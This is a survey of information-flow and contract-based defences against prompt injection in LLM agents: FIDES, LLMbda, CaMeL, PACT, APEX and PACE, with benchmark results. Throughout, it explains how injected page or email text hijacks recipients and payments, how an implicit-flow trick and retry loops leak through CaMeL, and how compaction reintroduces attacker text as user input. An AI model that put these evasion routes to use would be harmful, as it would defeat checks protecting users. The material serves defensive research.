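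A cast between labels relies on the value arriving with the correct label. In a conventional language, the label of an operation's result can be computed from the labels of its inputs, so a number computed from a secret and a public value becomes secret. The output of a language model is harder to label because any word of it might depend on any word of the input. LLMbda conservatively labels a conversation according to everything the program has sent to it, so one untrusted page makes the whole conversation untrusted.

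## Can a value's origin be followed through a language model?

A conventional program can compute a result's label from the labels of its inputs, but any word of a language model's output may depend on any word of its input. The safe rule is therefore to give the output the same trust level as the least trusted item in the conversation.

If every source is labeled correctly, this rule never gives a value too much trust, but it gives most values too little. Much of the research is therefore about how to keep untrusted text out of the conversations in which a model chooses actions.

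### How one page makes everything untrusted

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the labels T for trusted and U for untrusted. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the less trusted one, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. If the messages in a conversation have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the model's reply gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

One U among a thousand messages makes the reply untrusted. In the mail example, this happens at the third step:

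| Step | Label of the new text | Planner's conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the summary and the email | T | T |
| The planner calls the browser tool | T | T |
| The summarising agent reads the page and returns a summary | U | U |
| The planner calls the mail tool | U | U |

The last label applies to the recipient, the body and the decision to send anything. A mail tool that requires a trusted recipient will therefore reject the call. It would also reject the call if the page were harmless and the planner had correctly copied the colleague's address from the user's request, because the page could have affected the address.

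One untrusted item also makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announces an experimental release of Costa and colleagues' system, acknowledges this.

Costa and colleagues tested label checks with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday agent tasks with injection attacks. When nobody attacked it, an agent with a single conversation completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. The checks stopped every attack, while 152 had succeeded without them.

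A label can also list everyone who could have written a value. The join then combines the lists, so a reply based on the user's request, a web page and an email carries three names. This is more useful for assigning blame than a bare U. But after twenty web pages the list has more than twenty names, and it doesn't show whose sentence changed the recipient.

Costa and colleagues mention that one can shorten the list by finding the messages that influenced a reply and generating the reply again from those alone. The new reply can carry fewer labels because the other messages weren't in the model's input. Untrusted text might still influence which messages the method keeps.

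### A planner that never reads the page

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this separation keeps untrusted data from tainting the planner's context and so allows more flexible label checks.

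The mail example would run like this:

1. The planner calls the browser tool. Ordinary software stores the page in a variable called *page* and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise *page*. The software stores the answer as *summary*.
3. The planner calls the mail tool with the colleague's address, copied from the user's request, and the name *summary* as the body.
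4. The software replaces the name with the stored text and sends the email.

The added sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The recipient keeps its T label and the body has a U label. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the idea further by having its planner write a whole program from the user's request before any tool runs. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a custom interpreter then tracks the provenance of the program's data and checks a policy before each tool call. Because a program now moves the values, the interpreter can compute most labels the conventional way and needs the lowest-trust rule only for the quarantined model's short conversations.

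Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the previous result. It hides only the parts of a result that would lower the planner's trust level. For example, the planner might see an email's date, but only a variable name in place of its text. Each sensitive tool has a policy about labels. A messaging tool's policy can require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but accept an untrusted message.

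Some tasks require looking inside a variable. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether one does. FIDES can have the quarantined model check for such a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. The answer still comes from untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to choose it, but it can carry only one bit. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence.

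The AgentDojo experiments did not include restricted answers. They gave these completion rates for GPT-4o without attacks:

| Task suite | One conversation, no checks | One conversation, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three suites. In the travel suite, the single-conversation agent lost nothing because the policies let many tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaked. GPT-4o, however, often struggled to use the variables there. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

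FIDES also blocked every attack, but only with its checks on. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue the task. So if a planner can read hidden text, hiding it protects the planner only when something also checks the labels afterwards.

Costa and colleagues prove a fairly narrow formal guarantee called explicit secrecy. It covers secrets that a tool copies directly, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the tool calls. They considered noninterference, a stronger property, too restrictive for a practical agent.

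### Labels built into the language

Garby and colleagues set out to prove noninterference for a whole programming language, LLMbda. They also argue that the split between two models doesn't have to be a fixed part of an agent's architecture. An LLMbda program can create the split with a few operations.

A label in LLMbda is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The empty set means trusted and public, and the join of two labels is their union. The conversation also has a label, the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to it.

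| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| @e | Sends e to the model as a prompt and returns the reply |
| fork e | Runs e in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy |
| clear | Empties the conversation |
| assert l e | Stops the program unless the label of e is within l |
| endorse l e | Gives e the level of trust in label l, without making secrets public |

A program creates a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and sending it the untrusted prompt. The main conversation is unchanged when the fork ends. The returned answer keeps its U label wherever the program uses it.

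The model's reply can be code, which LLMbda runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. An injection may make the model write a malicious program, but everything that program computes will be untrusted.

Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an email task adapted from the CaMeL paper. The user wants to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote the last email, but text injected into that email asks for a cancellation instead. A GPT-4o agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation. In the other version, the planner wrote its program before anything opened the email. The program extracted the sender's address with a quarantined call, then sent a reminder with fixed wording.

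The mail function in that example requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, because the address has to come from the email. Injected text could therefore still redirect the reminder to another address, and the policy would allow it. This is the reverse of the report's mail example, where the page supplies the body and must not affect the recipient. The labels work the same way in both examples, but a developer has to decide which arguments to protect.

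### What the theorem guarantees

Noninterference means that changing untrusted inputs can't change trusted results. Suppose the mail program runs twice, with the same request but different pages. If the program were deterministic, noninterference would require every trusted value to be the same both times. But a language model can give different answers to identical prompts, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead.

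Some runs may never finish, because a page may cause an endless loop or a failed check. Let μ be the probability of each trusted result with the first page, and ν the probability with the second. Each sums to less than 1 if some of its runs don't finish. The theorem guarantees a third distribution ω that is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result and sums to no more than 1.

For example, suppose the first page leads to the colleague's address in 90% of runs, and the rest don't finish. The second page could lead to the same address in 80% of runs, because ω could give that address a probability of 0.9. But the second page could not lead to the attacker's address in 80% of runs, because ω would then need to give at least 0.9 to the colleague's address and 0.8 to the attacker's. These add up to 1.7, and probabilities can't total more than 1.

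If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise the difference between them has a limit:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

Here d is the probability that a run doesn't finish, and Δ is the statistical distance. For complete distributions, Δ is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. If 10% of runs with one page don't finish and 20% of runs with the other don't, the distance is at most 0.15.

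The guarantee doesn't require the model to behave well, so it applies even if an attacker fully controls the model's replies. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof checker, and the theorem covers the same interpreter that calls the model. But the guarantee does depend on several conditions:

- The program contains no endorsements. If it contains any, the theorem still protects secrets but no longer guarantees that untrusted text can't affect trusted values.
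- Developers label every source correctly and put a check at every sensitive tool. LLMbda treats a value without a label as trusted and public.
- The program contains all its data sources. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation, since real tools are outside the program.
- The model's reply depends only on the conversation the program sent. By implication, a model service with a memory of earlier conversations would create a path that the labels don't cover.

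### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. One involves an assignment that the program skips. Suppose an injected instruction tries to reveal whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email directly from a branch that tests the balance, but a classic trick from the 1970s gets around this:

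1. Set *tmp* and *rich* to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the email.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes *tmp* and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in step 3, so *rich* stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, step 3 sets *rich* to false and no email goes out. The recipient can tell whether the balance is high from whether an email arrives. This leak occurs because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so skipping step 3 leaves *rich* public even though its value depends on the balance.

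This example is about a secret, but the same gap would presumably let a web page affect a trusted value. If step 2 tested the page's text instead of the balance, the page could determine whether *rich* stayed true without *rich* being marked as untrusted. Garby and colleagues also report a more direct failure, in which CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into fixed text.

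LLMbda closes the gap by stopping any program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. It also stops any program that tries to add to a trusted conversation from inside a branch that depends on untrusted data.

The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a CaMeL program fails, an ordinary Python loop calls the planner to write another, and that loop doesn't track labels. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems allow a one-bit leak, but a loop that keeps retrying could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

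*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and dynamic features make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a language designed for security.

### Results on the banking tasks

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. Randori avoids the retry problem because its planner tests and repairs a program on invented data, then writes the final version before any real data arrives. The planner may include endorsements in the final version.

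They ran 16 AgentDojo banking tasks three times each. The table gives the number completed out of 48 when nobody attacked the agent.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsements | Not tested | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Randori, whose checks were always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. But with only 16 different tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

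Endorsements probably explain only part of Randori's lead over CaMeL. Garby and colleagues gave Randori somewhat looser policies, and even without endorsements it completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18.

They then paired each task with nine attacks and tested Randori with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked GPT-5.2 to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner's program endorsed the payment details from the file, as the task required. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't do the task.

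Many of the 1,296 runs were easy to defend. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the planner's program would never include, so separating the planner from untrusted text was generally enough to stop the attack. The attack succeeded in two of the 423 runs from the other 47 pairs, which is a better measure of what the labels and policies add.

That separation can also fail. When a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file exactly, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. The file therefore controlled the agent even though the planner never read it. Two attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off.

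### Endorsements as a place for blame

Garby and colleagues' rules imply where to assign blame, although they don't discuss it themselves. In LLMbda, only an endorsement can raise the trust given to a value. If every source was labeled correctly and an attacker's text still ends up as a trusted recipient, some endorsement must have let it through (leaving aside the small effect of unfinished runs). An engineer could therefore start by checking the program's endorsements instead of every model call.

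It would therefore make sense to give each endorsement a blame label naming whoever vouched for the value. This is an inference from LLMbda's rules, not a feature of the language. If the user asked the agent to write to the contact address on the page, the program would have to endorse that address, and the label could name the user's request. If the planner endorsed an address that the user never mentioned, the label would name the planner. In both cases, the label would identify a decision that someone can change.

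An attacker couldn't easily shift the blame by adding an endorsement. Endorsements have no effect in code that the model generated from untrusted text, because everything that code computes stays untrusted. The exception is when an earlier endorsement has already marked that text as trusted.

Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that prevents such chains by marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a value that already has a mark. Replacing the mark with a set of names would record who vouched for each value. Their theorems allow many systems of labels, so this change might not need a new proof. But the names would accumulate under the lowest-trust rule, so a model's reply in a conversation with ten endorsed values could carry ten names, much like Transient's long lists of boundaries.

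Endorsements can also be narrow. Suppose the user wants the summary to go to Ana or Ben, whichever the page lists as its editor. The program could endorse the answer only if it is Ana's or Ben's address. The page could then make the agent choose the wrong colleague, but it couldn't introduce a third address.

Source labels need names as well. Microsoft's release treats unlabelled tools as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label the browser tool has in effect endorsed every web page, even though the program contains no explicit endorsement.

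### When a summary replaces the conversation

A long conversation eventually exceeds what a model can read at once. Many agents then use compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier messages and the agent continues from the summary. Under the lowest-trust rule, the summary is untrusted if the conversation included an untrusted page. An LLMbda program could clear the conversation and start again from the summary, but sending the summary would make the new conversation untrusted too.

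In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each time, the software inserted its summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. Text from web pages, tools and attackers can therefore reappear in a message meant for the user's own words.

This matters for defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. One of them, Progent, has a model read the request and list the permitted tool calls before the agent acts. In one banking example, a user asks about their spending, and an injected instruction tries to send money to an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the user didn't ask for a payment. The summary then lists the transfer as unfinished work, and the next list of permitted calls includes it.

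Fei and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of its position. Progent's new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary appeared as a user message, and in none of 28 cases when the same text appeared as a tool result.

Even a clear instruction from the user gave little protection. In another test, the user stated the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice gave a different number but no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

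| Source of the new policy | Policies that allowed payment to the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| Summary, with GPT-4o writing the policy | 91% |
| Summary, with GPT-5.5 writing the policy | 59% |
| The user's own messages, with either model | 0% |

When GPT-5.4 Mini then acted on the summary, it completed the attacker's transfer in 33 of 80 runs.

Progent normally writes one policy for a whole session, so a later summary can't change it. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request instead, because the agent completed the user's second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way, but in only 7 of 60 with a fixed policy. The test therefore shows what can happen when permissions are updated throughout a long conversation, not how Progent behaves by default.

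Better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Take any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove that

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the statistical distance between them. If the forgery looks exactly like a genuine notice, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often. This fits what they found in practice. Two recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they left most account numbers unflagged when the attacker presented them as ordinary data.

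Their solution keeps the record of authorship outside the model. Software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves it unchanged through the compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the policy receives only the tagged messages. If any of these messages is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked tasks where the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 of the user's tasks when the summary was presented as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

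This protects what the user said. But if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the same bound applies, and the system needs a way to authenticate the notice.

CaMeL resisted the attacks better because it attaches permissions to individual values. After compaction, attacks succeeded in 3 of 36 banking runs. None succeeded once the researchers removed the injected text from the summary, so CaMeL's planner had probably treated some of that text as part of the user's request.

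Stored memory can lose provenance in similar ways. An agent may be able to edit a project's instruction file, which Claude Code loads as a user message in the next session. Fei and colleagues also describe research in which memory systems, even without an attacker, kept a claim but dropped the limits on who could act on it, or recorded permissions that nobody had given. They cite a proof by Yedidel Louck that a system has to set a memory's origin when storing it, because later checks of the memory's content or history can't reliably recover that origin.

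Microsoft is considering labels that decay when an agent compacts its conversation. This could make long sessions more usable, but if a label weakened just because a model had rewritten the text, compaction would amount to an endorsement that can't be attributed to anyone.

Permissions are easier to preserve than origins. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that keeps permissions out of the text. When an agent starts, the system creates tokens for the permissions the agent has received, and a file or network operation needs the matching token. Summaries can't create tokens, and the system keeps the original messages in a permanent log. But a token doesn't record who influenced the agent's choice. An agent with permission to email anyone could still send an email to an attacker's address that appeared in a summary.

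## What do contracts on tool arguments block, and at what cost?

Permission to send email doesn't specify who may choose the address. PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a defence by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument of a tool its own contract. In the mail example, the page may fill in the body but may not set the recipient. PACT is based partly on gradual typing and higher-order contracts.

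### Roles, trust levels and sources

A PACT contract assigns each argument one of six roles:

- *target*: where an action goes, such as a recipient, a web address or a file path;
- *command*: code or a query that the tool will run;
- *credential*: a password or another secret;
- *content*: text that the action carries, such as the body of a message;
- *selector*: which object the tool acts on, such as an ID or a filter;
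- *control*: a flag that changes how the tool behaves, such as permission to overwrite a file.

Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing. Each value also has one of four trust levels:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

Constants from the agent's own software are TRUSTED, and user input is USER. Structured results from internal tools are TOOL_OUTPUT. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and results from outside services are EXTERNAL. An argument's role sets the minimum level it needs. By default, a target needs at least USER and a credential needs TRUSTED, while content may be EXTERNAL.

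PACT keeps a provenance tag for every value v:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value, and τ(v) is its trust level. B(v) lists obligations, which are steps that must happen before anyone uses the value (a confirmation from the user, for instance). When two values combine, so do their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

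The result keeps all the sources and obligations and takes the lower trust level. Before a tool runs, the monitor applies three tests to each argument vᵢ:

τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢᵐⁱⁿ,  O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅,  B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged

Here τᵢᵐⁱⁿ is the minimum level, Fᵢ is a set of forbidden sources, Rᵢ lists obligations that the argument itself imposes, and Discharged is the set of obligations already met. A single failed test blocks the whole call.

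Suppose the mail tool's contract requires USER for the recipient, forbids the page as a source for it, and accepts an EXTERNAL body. There are no obligations. The summary combines the user's instruction with the page, so its tag is

merge(⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩, ⟨{page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩) = ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩.

| Value | Argument | Trust test | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Body | EXTERNAL ≥ EXTERNAL, passes | No forbidden sources, passes |
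| The colleague's address | Recipient | USER ≥ USER, passes | {user} ∩ {page} = ∅, passes |
| The attacker's address | Recipient | EXTERNAL ≥ USER, fails | {page} ∩ {page} = {page}, fails |

The attacker's address, which comes from the page alone, fails both tests, and the monitor blocks the call.

The source test matters in longer chains, though it seems redundant here. A tool's output gets its trust level from that tool's contract, so text from a page can come out of a reformatting tool marked TOOL_OUTPUT, but its set of sources still includes the page. When Fan and colleagues turned off this tracking of earlier steps in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% with no gain in completed tasks.

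The monitor has no access to the planner's internals, so it infers an argument's source by comparing the argument with earlier values. An exact match with something the user typed gets the user's tag, and an exact match with a tool's output gets that output's tag. The monitor also detects some simple transformations of earlier values. If the source is still unclear, it gives an authority-bearing argument a low-trust tag and queries a language model about any other argument.

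This matching lets the legitimate email through. Under the lowest-trust rule, even a correctly copied address becomes untrusted once the planner has read the summary. PACT treats the copy as trusted because the user typed the same string. This guarantee is weaker, since by these rules PACT would also accept the address of Ben, whom the user mentioned but didn't want to tell yet.

Fan and colleagues also exclude two kinds of attack from PACT's guarantee. The page could cause the planner to call a dangerous tool using only trusted values, or it could supply harmful text for a content argument.

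### Why finer contracts block less

A developer may not know enough about a tool to give every argument a role. PACT therefore has four levels of precision:

| Level | What the monitor requires | The honest email |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | TRUSTED for every argument | Blocked, because the colleague's address is only USER |
| L1 | One minimum level for all arguments | Blocked if the minimum is USER, because the body is EXTERNAL |
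| L2 | A separate minimum for each role | Allowed |
| L3 | The same as L2, with narrow exceptions | Allowed |

An L3 exception is a limited endorsement. If the user asks the agent to write to the contact address on the page, a trusted procedure such as a confirmation could issue a certificate for that address. The certificate specifies which failed test it covers, which roles it applies to and how much trust it can confer. The page is still recorded as a source of the address, and a certificate for using the text as a recipient doesn't allow it to be used as a shell command.

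If M₀ to M₃ are the monitors at the four levels, Fan and colleagues prove that

blocked(M₀) ⊇ blocked(M₁) ⊇ blocked(M₂) ⊇ blocked(M₃).

Moving from L1 to L2 relaxes the requirement for content and keeps it for targets, commands and credentials. The newly allowed calls therefore differ in what they carry, while the page still can't decide where they go. The proof takes this for granted, because it covers only refinements that never let a source set an authority-bearing argument the coarser contract would have protected. (Taken literally, that condition rules out the paper's own step from L0 to L2, which starts accepting recipients the user typed. It makes sense if it applies only to untrusted sources.)

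An L0 contract accepts almost nothing, so a developer who knows little about a tool gets a safe agent that can't do much. This is partly the reverse of gradual typing, in which the dynamic type accepts any value, so removing a type removes a check. With perfect provenance, PACT blocked every attack at every level and completed 8.3% of benign cases at L0, 58.3% at L1 and all of them at L2 and L3.

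### Seventeen scenarios with perfect provenance

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios in which the monitor received the correct source of every value. The reported error counts imply nine benign actions and eight attacks:

| Defence | Benign actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| FIDES, reimplemented | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
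| PACT at L2 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

PACT also made no mistakes on 50 further scenarios, or on 30 attacks written after its contracts were final. But these tests supply correct tags and depend on the same distinction that PACT enforces, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the rule works as intended.

The comparison with the other two systems is weaker still. Fan and colleagues reimplemented the two systems' enforcement rules for this test and treated each system as making one decision per call. They prove that any monitor that works this way must either block the honest email or allow the hijacked one, since the body of both emails comes from the page. But the real FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

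### AgentDojo with inferred provenance

The more realistic test used AgentDojo with automatically written contracts and inferred sources. On the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks and blocked every attack. Out of 97 tasks and 27 attacks, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
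|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen-plus | 59 | 29 | 44 | 3 |
| Qwen-max | 45 | 29 | 37 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 28 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 30 | 45 | 3 |

PACT completed 8 to 15 more tasks than CaMeL on the last three models, though using it still reduced the number of completed tasks by 4 to 13.

The security result is much less informative. The test had only 27 attacks, and undefended models already scored between 88.9% and 96.3%, so PACT had at most three attacks to stop on any model. The difference between 96.3% and 100% is one attack. Even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to about 88%.

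The paper also reports inconsistent results for the two weaker models. Its main table gives PACT 100% security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, but the text gives 96.3% for both. The ablation table also has 96.3%, next to a utility figure that matches Qwen-turbo's.

That ablation tested whether roles matter. Requiring USER for every argument stopped all 27 attacks but let the agent complete only 14 tasks. Accepting EXTERNAL for every argument let it complete 18 tasks and stopped 25 attacks, no better than the undefended Qwen-turbo. With PACT, the agent completed 18 tasks and 26 attacks were stopped. On this benchmark, PACT's roles therefore allowed four more tasks than the USER rule but stopped one fewer attack, and they stopped one more attack than the EXTERNAL rule with the same number of tasks completed. In the controlled scenarios, removing roles cut utility from 100% to 40%.

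A larger test was available in *AgentDojo* (2024), which pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task, giving hundreds of cases. The choice of attack matters even more than the number of cases. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several groups of AgentDojo attacks on newer models and reported the group with the highest success rate for each model. Without a defence, those attacks succeeded 48% of the time on Qwen-3.8-27B and at least 99.8% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a GPT-5.6 model. CaMeL, which had a perfect record in Fan and colleagues' table, let through 0.3%, 28% and 36% of attacks on the three models, respectively.

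PACE is itself a monitor at the tool boundary, though Li and colleagues didn't compare it with PACT. It combines a check on paths, which looks for routes from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, with a check on whether the user's request authorises the action's effects. An ablation on a subset of AgentDojo cases separated the two:

| Checks switched on | Attack success | Tasks completed |
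|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

Blocking every suspicious path stopped the attacks but also blocked most of the legitimate work. Checking authority stopped the same attacks while blocking far less of that work. This result supports PACT's main idea better than PACT's own AgentDojo scores do. The full system could restore a call that the path check had blocked if the authority check approved it, but Li and colleagues' guarantee about paths doesn't cover those restored calls.

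### One number from an untrusted notice

PACT writes a contract for each tool and reuses it for every request. *APEX* (October 2026) describes a defence that writes a new contract for each request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract specifies how each argument may get its value.

In one AgentDojo case, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of €100, and an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment. The contract for this request allows the following steps:

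1. Get the text of the notice and the list of scheduled payments.
2. Find the rent payment in the list and copy its details, including the recipient and the current amount.
3. Extract the increase from the notice.
4. Add the increase to the current amount.
5. Update the payment, taking each of its six arguments from a specified earlier step.

The notice can therefore supply one number and nothing else. When the agent follows the injection, it proposes the right amount, 1,200, with the attacker's account as the recipient. APEX works out the set of values that the contract permits for each argument k, given what the tools returned. It rejects the call if any proposed value vₖ is outside its set:

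vₖ ∉ ⟦Jₖ⟧

Jₖ is the contract's justification for the argument, and the double brackets mean the set of values it permits. For the recipient, that set contains only the account in the existing rent payment. The attacker's account isn't in it, so the call fails. APEX then restores the correct account, checks the call again and completes the update.

PACT's default rules require USER trust for a recipient, but the landlord's account number comes from the banking tool and the user never typed it. PACT would therefore block the legitimate payment too, unless a developer had written a looser contract or an L3 exception. APEX can also exclude Ben, provided its contract ties the recipient to the colleague's address.

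But whoever controls the notice still controls the increase. A forged increase of €1,000 would pass the same checks and overpay the landlord.

Some arguments are too open-ended for a list of permitted values. In another case, a user asks for a login script, and a poisoned instruction file tells the agent to include a hidden administrator account. The contract allows any code that implements the login, so the script passes the value check. As a second defence, APEX replaces the username and password in the file with unique random markers before the agent reads them. When the markers appear in the proposed script, APEX detects that the agent has copied material it had no reason to use for the task.

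On AgentDojo, *APEX* reports these results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 97 tasks without attacks and 629 attack cases:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% |
| Spotlighting | 94.8% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0% |

APEX stopped about 107 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far more than PACT had the chance to stop. But these attacks were easy to defend against. Li and colleagues' most effective group of attacks succeeded almost every time against the same model. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, stopped all but one attack and completed more tasks than APEX.

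On another benchmark, injections tried to make the agent call tools that the attacker had added. Spotlighting let 51% of those attacks through. APEX blocked all of them, even after researchers revised the attacks against it.

The main drawback was false alarms. The value check wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 74 of the 629 AgentDojo attack cases and in 218 of 5,486 cases across all six benchmarks, while the markers caused no false alarms. The paper analyses only one successful attack, which told the agent to write an economic report that favoured the United States. The agent was allowed to write the report, and slanted wording contains no marker to detect.

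### Approval is not permission

PACT and APEX check the values in a call. In a pipeline with several agents, the last one may also rely on another agent's approval. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a four-agent pipeline to test what happens when that approval is worthless:

- the Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order;
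- the Researcher retrieves and summarises documents;
- the Validator decides whether to approve the action;
- the Executor carries it out on a database of emails.

The Executor requires a cryptographically signed token that works once, for one task and one set of resources. A separate program, the policy oracle, then checks whether the policy permits the action. It never reads the retrieved documents or the Validator's reasons.

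The researchers measured judgment and action separately. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacks on unsafe tasks in which the Validator's review was skipped or overridden. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

In the main attack, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and approved everything, so the Judgment Bypass Rate was 100% by design. The Unsafe Action Rate was also 100% without the token and oracle. With them it fell to zero, because approval from the still-compromised Validator was no longer enough.

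An ablation tested the tokens and the oracle separately against an attacker who held the signing secret and could produce valid tokens. The oracle alone stopped every attack, while tokens alone stopped none. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They didn't test an attacker without the secret, against whom the tokens should help.

The result of zero should be interpreted cautiously because the oracle's first policy copied the labels that the researchers used to mark tasks as safe or unsafe, so it could hardly fail. A second, handwritten policy had no access to the labels and gave the same result, but the same team wrote it and it covered only 60 tasks.

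In a weaker attack, the researchers planted a false approval in a retrieved document. The Validator became stricter, approving no unsafe tasks but also rejecting 49.1% of safe ones, an error the oracle can't correct. An extra model call that deleted such claims before they reached the Validator cut these false rejections to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, all of which the oracle blocked.

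### What a blocked call leaves unexplained

PACT's published algorithm returns either BLOCK or ALLOW. It does not identify a responsible party, although when an argument fails a test, the monitor has a record of the argument, the test and the sources listed in the argument's tag.

APEX keeps more of this information. A rejection identifies the argument with no valid justification, and a marker identifies the piece of text that the agent copied. The system uses these records to repair the call or restart the task without the poisoned text, but not to decide which component was responsible.

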